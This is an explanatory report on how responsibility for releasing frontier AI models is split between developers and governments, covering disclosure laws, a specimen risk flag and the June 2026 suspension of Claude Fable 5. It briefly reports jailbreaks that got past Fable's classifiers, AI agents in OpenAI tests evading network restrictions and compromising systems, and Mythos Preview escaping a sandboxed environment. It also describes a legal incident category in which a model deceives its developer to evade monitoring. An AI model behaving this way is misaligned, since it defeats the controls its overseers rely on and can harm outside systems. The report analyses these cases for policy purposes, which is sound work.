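# Dividing responsibility between AI developers and governments for releasing frontier models

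## What a release decision involves and who can make it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The skills that make the models useful also make them dangerous, because a model that can repair a bank's software can also look for ways to break into it. There is no single legal definition of a frontier model. A 2023 United States order identified them by the amount of computing used to train them, and a 2026 order identifies them by their skill at hacking, which officials measure in classified tests.

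Releasing a model means making it available to anyone outside the company that built it. Until recently, the company alone decided whether a release was safe enough. In June 2026, United States export controls led Anthropic to take its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, offline, as Axios reported in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. This showed that the government could stop a release, but the government had no settled procedure for doing so.

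### From internal use to open weights

Developers tend to give people access to their models in steps, starting with their own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Internal use does not count as release, but it can still do harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face.

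Developers usually give trusted partners access next. In April 2026 Anthropic sent a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations through Project Glasswing, and TechSpot reports that they found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Companies used to choose these partners themselves. By July the Trump administration had begun to dictate who got access, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

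With public access, anyone can use the model, but it stays on the developer's servers. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. The developer loses these controls with an open-weight release, because anyone can download the model's parameters, remove the safeguards and keep a copy indefinitely.

One model can be at two of these stages at once. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when the classifiers were on and nobody was trying to evade them.

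Attackers try to get around a model's safeguards, and a method that does this is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks. Outsiders seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that probably nobody can rule out such jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

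A release decision covers a model, its safeguards and its audience together. The right decision can change after launch, even if the model stays the same, because someone has found a way past the safeguards.

### Five tasks

Risk managers in other industries have long divided their work into stages. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the usual ones in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*: planning (which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable), identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with reporting alongside them. For a release, it helps to divide the work into five tasks that different parties can do: finding the risk, reporting it, judging how serious it is, fixing it, and deciding whether the release goes ahead.

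The table shows roughly where each task stands in the United States in late 2026.

| Task | Who has the knowledge | Who has the legal power | Who is liable for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The developer, and outside testers if it lets them in | The developer; federal testing is voluntary on paper | The developer |
| Report | The developer | California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws | The developer, for a false or missing report |
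| Judge | The developer knows the model; security agencies know the attackers | The developer, by default | The developer; officials seldom |
| Fix | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Decide | No single party | The developer, by default; the government has improvised with export controls | The developer; officials seldom |

The last column is the least settled. Product-liability law generally places responsibility on whoever made the design choices, in this case the developer, although when a stranger misuses the model, those choices lead to harm only indirectly. The Federal Tort Claims Act bars damages claims over an agency's discretionary decisions, so an agency that wrongly clears or blocks a model will rarely have to pay damages.

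Rosenbacke and colleagues also write that different parties hold the ability to build models, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, and that no structure connects these parties. Outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it but cannot stop it, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

### Self-policing, reporting and repeal

At first the companies did all five tasks under rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets capability thresholds and calls for risk reports, executive approval and in some cases outside review (Wang, 2026, *Final Authority in AI Governance*), but Anthropic still makes the decision.

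The first federal duty covered reporting. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and it told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from companies developing powerful models:

- their training activities, current and planned, and the security around them
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to expose its dangers, and what the company had done in response

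Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey the industries that national defence relies on. Commerce began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers, and in September 2024 it proposed a standing rule (Inside Government Contracts, 2024). None of this gave anyone the power to stop a release, so a company could launch a model the next day after reporting alarming red-team results.

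President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine new models before release but does not require a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October, however, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*.

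### Four ways to divide the work

Most current proposals fit one of four arrangements. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A developer plans to release a model called Kestrel to the public in thirty days. The developer's staff discover that Kestrel can break into a common type of hospital software without human help. A filter blocks such requests, but one tester spent six hours looking for a way past it and found a jailbreak that works.

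Under **disclosure only**, the developer must tell the government or the public what it tested, what it found and what it did about it. Officials may check the account and penalise a false one, but they may not delay the launch. California's Senate Bill 53 is the main working example. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Kestrel's developer files a report on the jailbreak, explains why it expects its monitoring to catch attackers, and launches on day thirty. If it has misjudged its monitoring, hospitals will be the first to discover the mistake, when they are attacked.

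Under **government evaluation without blocking power**, a public body tests the model and its safeguards before launch and gives its findings to the developer, who remains free to launch. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which received access to major new models before and after their public release. In Kestrel's case, government testers repeat the jailbreak in four hours and find a second one. The developer now has an assessment from people who don't profit from the launch, and it can't claim that it didn't know about the jailbreaks if they lead to a hospital outage. It can still launch on day thirty without fixing either one. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can also refuse it, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as one of the gaps in Executive Order 14409.

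Under **intervention if the developer fails to act**, the developer gets the first chance to fix a flagged risk, and it knows the deadline and the required standard in advance. The government can restrict, delay or reverse the release only if the developer misses the deadline or the standard. Suppose the deadline is day twenty. The developer retrains its filter, testers fail to bypass it in 200 hours of attempts, and Kestrel launches on time without a government order. If the jailbreak had still worked on day twenty, the agency could have limited Kestrel to trusted partners until the developer fixed it.

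Under **prior approval**, a developer cannot lawfully launch a model until a regulator agrees, and the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring a licence to train a model, to release its weights and to offer access over the internet. It draws on aviation, where the regulator certifies an aircraft's design and then separately certifies its manufacture. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which a regulator would read independent test results and either authorise the model or require more tests, safeguards or training. Even if Kestrel's developer has a sound filter by day twenty, it cannot launch on day thirty unless the regulator has finished its review.

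The arrangements differ most when officials do nothing because they lack staff or cannot agree. Kestrel still launches if the law requires only disclosure, or an evaluation that cannot block the release. It also launches where government may intervene, unless the law automatically freezes a release when the developer misses the deadline. If the law requires prior approval, Kestrel does not launch. Prior approval therefore protects the public better when government is inattentive, but it also makes government delays do much more harm.

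### Whom experts hold responsible

In the largest survey on this question, experts assigned responsibility to both AI developers and governments. The survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

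| Group | Median responsibility rating |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 across nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 across most risks |
| Affected members of the public | 2–3 across most risks |

The experts also judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable to harm, but expected others to prevent it. One participant held governments more responsible than companies: "It ultimately falls on them to protect the public."

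These ratings do not establish who should decide on a release. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single score. A developer might get a 5 because only it can repair the model, while a government might get a 5 because it ought to act when the developer does not. Most panel members were also judging other people's duties, since only nine worked at a frontier AI company and twelve in government. The ratings do count against any arrangement that gives either developers or governments no role.

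### Should the developer decide?

The case for letting the developer decide is that it knows how it trained the model, how its tests work and where they are weak, and that it sees new dangers first. For this reason, Wang defends strong developer control over the release of frontier capabilities, although he wants businesses that use AI to decide what it does in their own operations. He worries about developers having "authority without consequence", since a company may judge a model's dangers well in general and still know little about the hospital or bank where the harm would occur.

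The case against letting developers decide is that they profit from release. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told Axios that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast". Good intentions do not remove the problem. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the whole burden, while the benefit goes to society at large. Their panel estimated a 16.6% chance that, if nothing changed, competitive racing would lead to catastrophe by 2030, defined as harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

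The developer's superior knowledge is a strong reason for it to find and fix risks, but a weaker reason for it to have the final say. It can share much of what it knows through reports and by giving testers access, but it cannot remove its own commercial interest in the decision. Giving government the final say also has risks, because officials can decide in secret and with little public approval. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, described the handling of Fable 5 to Axios as "very ad hoc".

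Toner would divide control between developers and government, with a technically capable agency, outside audits and legal liability for companies that take unreasonable risks. She doubts that the main check should come at release, because any step required before a launch will be under pressure to finish quickly. She proposes instead assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near. An agency doing these assessments would still depend heavily on what the company chose to tell it.

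## How a developer should flag a risk

A flag is a report to a responsible body that a model carries a specific serious risk. Outside testers sometimes file flags, but the developer usually does, because it tests the model first and may be the only party that knows about the danger. A flag covers one danger in enough detail for someone else to act, so it is narrower than a system card, the document in which a company describes a new model and the many tests it ran.

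Much of today's reporting law resembles the scheme proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The scheme sorted a developer's information into three groups and specified who would receive each. Only government would receive information about how the company trains and deploys its models. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of risks and harms, and descriptions of the safeguards. The scheme also covered near misses, which AI incident databases at the time left out because they recorded only harm that had already happened.

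### What to put in a flag

The flag should begin by precisely naming the ability the developer found in the model, such as breaking into hospital software, or the weakness it found in the safeguards, such as a jailbreak that gets past a filter. The two need different repairs, and a phrase like "elevated cyber risk" leaves unclear which one the developer has found.

Next, the developer should describe the test and its limits. For biological risks, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting the test method, the size and skills of the testing team, and any extra tools or training the testers gave the model. These details matter most when a test finds nothing, because two people with no special tools may fail where a well-equipped team would succeed. The developer should also list what it did not test.

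Comparing a model with existing tools and models shows how much risk it adds, but the result depends on the baseline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Some company policies have been looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in Anthropic's May 2025 policy saying that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company reasons this way, standards fall across the industry while no single company appears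 to have added much risk. A flag should therefore compare the model both with what people can do without AI and with the best model already available.

The developer should say who could use the model to cause harm. Officials can't rate the severity of a finding until they know whether the model saves an expert hacker two days or lets a novice do the expert's work.

The flag should then list the existing safeguards and how well they performed. None of the twelve company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The flag should also give a date for the planned fix and a test that will show whether it worked, because a developer can truthfully say "we are improving our filters" for years. The developer should then estimate the residual risk, the danger that will remain even if the fix succeeds.

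The flag should name the person accountable for it, and that person should have the authority to delay the launch. New York's new law requires large developers to give the state three named contacts, but those contacts are there to receive inquiries and need not have any say over a release.

### A specimen

The invented model Kestrel can serve again. On day one, with thirty days to go before the public release, its developer might file this flag:

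| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Kestrel can take control of a common type of hospital software without human help. A filter blocks such requests, but one jailbreak gets past it. |
| Test | In 40 attempts on a copy of the software with its usual settings, Kestrel succeeded 22 times. One tester then looked for jailbreaks and found one in six hours. |
| Limits of the test | No test on a network that staff were defending. No search for jailbreaks by a team or by another AI model. |
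| Comparison | A skilled person needs about three days; Kestrel needs 50 minutes. The developer's previous model succeeded once in 40 attempts, and the best open-weight model never did. |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone with a paid account who learns the jailbreak. Criminal groups would gain speed, and beginners would gain an ability they lack. |
| Safeguards in place | The filter, and account monitoring that noticed the tester after 35 minutes. |
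| Planned fix | Retrain the filter by day 20. The fix passes if outside testers fail to get past it in 200 hours. |
| Residual risk | Someone may find a new jailbreak after launch. Monitoring should catch most attacks, but this rests on one trial. The software's maker expects to repair the flaw by day 45. |
| Accountable person | Ruth Hallam, head of deployment, who can postpone the launch. |

An official with no background in AI could use this page to ask a government laboratory to repeat the 40 attempts, and to call Hallam on day 20 to find out whether the filter had passed. She might also notice that the launch comes fifteen days before the hospitals get their repair, and ask why Kestrel can't be released only to trusted partners until then.

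The developer could instead have written that internal testing had identified advanced cyber capabilities, that robust safeguards were in place and that monitoring would continue. All of this would be true, but it would give the official nothing to check and no date for following up.

### When to report, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report at fixed times or whenever a model crosses a capability threshold. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but a serious finding may go unreported until the next one. A threshold brings the report sooner, but the developer has to judge whether the model has crossed it and has reasons to decide that it hasn't.

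Flagging a risk during training gives security agencies the most warning and lets the company restrict the model before its own staff start to rely on it. But the model is still changing, so a test result from March might be wrong by May. Tests run shortly before release are more reliable, but by then the company has set a launch date. If Kestrel's developer had waited until day 29, nobody would have had time to repeat the test. A report made after an incident has the strongest evidence but comes too late to protect the first victims.

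A developer can flag a risk in a short report as soon as it confirms a finding, then correct the report as testing continues. California, New York and Illinois already let developers amend their incident reports this way.

Early flags also depend on regular testing, and company practice varies widely. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework tied new tests both to elapsed time and to increases in computing. The South Korean company Naver promised tests every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to a schedule.

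Kolt and colleagues want flags to go to a government body that can keep secrets, understand the reports, act impartially, and respond with adequate staff and legal authority. They suggest that different bodies could receive different reports, because few agencies have all four qualities. For example, a cybersecurity agency could receive the Kestrel flag, and a biosecurity agency could receive one about pathogens. The company that makes the software also needs to know about a software flaw, because it can repair the flaw for everyone.

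Rival developers should also hear about some dangers, since a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Under the 2024 scheme, only developers that contributed warnings would receive them, which gives companies a reason to join and share their own warnings.

Government testers, rival developers and the public need different levels of detail about the same risk. Government testers need the working jailbreak, while rivals may need only the general technique. The public should learn that the developer found a serious weakness, whether the developer has fixed it and what risk remains, but not how to exploit it, because publishing that would help attackers. An incident report can describe what a model did without revealing its design, training data or computing budget. Kolt and colleagues would also let developers remove their names from the versions that competitors see, but not from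 those sent to government.

Confidentiality eases only some of the developer's worries. A flag can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that must hand over its test results may decide to test less thoroughly, because it can't report what it hasn't found. The 2024 scheme addresses this with a legal safe harbour, which shields a company from liability arising from taking part in the reporting. Lawmakers would have to draw it narrowly, because if the shield also covered the release itself, a developer could flag a danger, launch anyway and escape responsibility for the harm.

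### What the law requires

California acted first. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act places binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

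The table shows the main reporting duties as of early December 2026. The Illinois deadlines come from the version the state Senate passed.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
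| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No; from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No; most duties from January 1, 2027 |
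| EU Code of Practice | New model with systemic risk | By the time it goes on the market | The EU's AI Office | Yes, for companies that signed |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for companies that signed |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois also copy California's rules on internal use and public reports.

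The state deadlines look strict, but the trigger is narrow. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares California's list of critical safety incidents, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The list has four entries:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
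- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three apply only after someone has been harmed. Kestrel's jailbreak fits none of the four, so its developer would have no incident to report in any of these states, even though it knows the model can break into hospitals. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have to report the AI agents that compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems during its internal tests in 2026. Because nobody was killed or injured, California's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and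 how much catastrophic risk their behaviour revealed. Lawyers could still be disputing both points when the fifteen-day reporting deadline passes.

The official form also covers much less than the specimen flag. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the developer to report the planned fix or the residual risk.

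A danger found before release may still reach the state through two other routes. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The law allows developers to publish the report on launch day, so officials may learn of a danger at the same time as the public.

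The European Code comes closest to requiring developers to flag risks before release. A company that has signed it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, its safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead, but the report may arrive as late as the day the model goes on sale. The Code also gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

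All three states let developers black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The states also exempt confidential incident reports from their public-records laws. From 2028, New York will publish the total number of incidents each year without identifying the companies involved.

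The state may struggle to tell whether a developer's report is accurate. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects the state to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Governor Gavin Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

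Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, calls this a first for a state AI law. Auditors may see the full documents, and their pay cannot depend on their findings. But in the version the Senate passed, state officials receive only a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private auditor paid by the developer would know more than the government. The audit tests whether the company followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

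Lawmakers have adopted the 2024 scheme's incident reports, risk assessments and confidential handling, but have mostly left out near misses. None of the three state laws sets up a way for developers to warn one another, and independent experts have no general right to see confidential findings. The scheme also built on a federal duty to report on training runs, which ended when President Biden's order was repealed. The states send their reports to emergency managers and a financial regulator, who will have to hire people who understand AI, though New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system.

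### How good the promises and reports are

State law holds large developers to their own published frameworks, so the wording matters. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

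The companies did best on release decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their rules on whether to go ahead with a model, and six scored 75%, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Their procedures for escalating a problem were much weaker. Nvidia scored 75%, partly because it promised regular safety drills, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. Meta and Microsoft had described in some detail how they would approve a launch but had written very little about what they would do in an emergency.

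Commitments to halt development were also weak. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy to halt when its safeguards fell short, and many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for their most important steps. Anthropic promised to notify a relevant authority if a model needed more than its basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to share information with authorities when a model posed a material risk to public safety. OpenAI made no commitment to alert outsiders if a model reached its most dangerous category.

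These scores measure what companies wrote down, so they depend on how much a company publishes and how well it drafts, regardless of how careful it is. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored. Even so, a regulator or auditor can hold a company only to what it has written, and most of these documents contain little to hold it to.

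A detailed report can also be wrong, and outsiders have few ways to find out. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on letting third parties repeat their tests of their models. Anthropic (50%) and OpenAI (25%) scored highest, but both left such checks to their own discretion. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They say the state also still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming reports. Few people can do this work. One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of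 Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which files them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known warning of 2026 came from Anthropic, which no law had required to hold its model back. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts the events. *Fortune* revealed in late March that Anthropic was building a powerful new model family, Mythos. The company first publicly discussed Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, describing it as a large advance in general ability and in hacking. By mid-April, it had said it would not release the model to the public.

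Anthropic's reason was that the model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer code. In the company's tests, it found flaws in every operating system and every browser, and it could combine small weaknesses in different parts of a program into a working attack. When Anthropic asked the model in one test to try to escape from a sealed computing environment, it got out and emailed one of its developers to tell him.

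Anthropic published a detailed system card and started Project Glasswing with about 20 organisations, so that banks, software companies and others that run critical systems could fix flaws in those systems before attackers found them. It also said it was working with the federal government. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which came out on June 9.

This flag was unusually complete. Anthropic named the ability and described the tests, and its plan for limited access followed from the kind of harm it feared. Outsiders could also check the central claim, because the partners were running the model on their own software. The weak point was that the same company found the danger, judged how serious it was, chose the remedy and picked the companies that would get protection first. A hospital or a small bank outside the group had no way to object. California's law doesn't address which companies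 should be included. It probably does require a transparency report for a release to partners, because its definition of deployment covers giving a model to third parties for use.

### Are such warnings marketing?

Sceptics say that a company which calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and customers that it has the best model in the world. The warning gets more attention than an ordinary launch and makes access feel like a privilege. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics accused it of hype, and when OpenAI released the full model that November, the feared wave of abuse did not come. Dramatic warnings may also help large companies by persuading lawmakers to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

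The reply is that Mythos Preview found real flaws. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's partners had found them in their own systems, and the partners had no obvious reason to exaggerate how insecure those systems were. Anthropic also held its strongest model back from general sale for about two months. Flagging a danger usually harms the developer too, and Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation among the reasons developers stay silent.

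Anthropic probably still had a commercial motive, but a warning can be good publicity and also be correct. A warning is useful, and not just an advertisement, if someone else can test it. Others can't test a claim that a model is "too powerful to release" unless the developer also reports the number of attempts, the comparisons and the limits. SB 53 gives developers a modest reason to avoid both exaggerating and downplaying catastrophic risk, because its ban on misleading statements covers both. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

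## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. About a day later, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide for almost three weeks. The administration said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic said the problem was minor.

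### Before the launch

Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic asked for a contract that ruled out using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The two sides then cooperated on the limited release of Mythos, but quarrelled over who should get it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing partly on the *Washington Post*, reports that the government approved a list of 111 trusted organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

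The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, which may help explain why officials chose them so quickly when a jailbreak turned up.

### June 9 to 11: the launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told government officials the date several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic later said that the government had explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic did not need approval, because testing under the week-old Executive Order 14409 was voluntary.

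Amazon's researchers soon found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Politico a different account, saying that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

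By Thursday night, Anthropic had learned of the technique from Amazon. According to Anthropic's side, the company did not yet know that the government saw a threat to national security.

### June 12: the ultimatum and the letter

On Friday morning Bessent met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials to decide what to do. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours...* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Politico's reconstruction of the day, cites a White House official who said the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof".

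Accounts differ on when officials first contacted Anthropic. One official told Axios they spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without detailing the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, who wanted him to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. He replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models.

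Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report published in News Times as *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

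In principle, Americans could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting everyone off. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Amodei phoned Lutnick that evening after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

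### Two accounts of the same afternoon

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI "czar", made the administration's public case the next day in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes. Unnamed officials gave more details to Axios and Politico. Anthropic gave its side on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and people close to the company provided further details.

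| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Should Fable have launched? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and launched anyway. | It had warned openly that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, and officials approved the launch. |
| How serious was the bypass? | It let people operate a cyberweapon, which cannot be minor. | It exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models can find. |
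| What evidence did officials have? | Amazon's report, which they had run past the NSA. | They gave Anthropic "only verbal evidence", and the letter had no specifics. |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours begging it to cooperate. | It had 90 minutes. |
| What did Anthropic do? | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. | It disputed the danger but did not refuse to resolve the issue. |

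Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence was only about what the government had provided. In the same statement, the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it had already heard from Amazon. It therefore knew roughly what the technique was, but not what the NSA had concluded or what fix would satisfy the officials on the phone.

Sacks claims that Anthropic refused both to fix the jailbreak and to withdraw the model, and the evidence for the second refusal is much better. According to administration sources in a reprinted Politico article, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling Fable, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A request for more time is hard to describe as a refusal to fix the jailbreak. But a source familiar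 with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. Sacks presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

Officials may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this suspicion in the conversations about Fable. If the suspicion was a reason for the order, fixing the jailbreak could not have resolved it.

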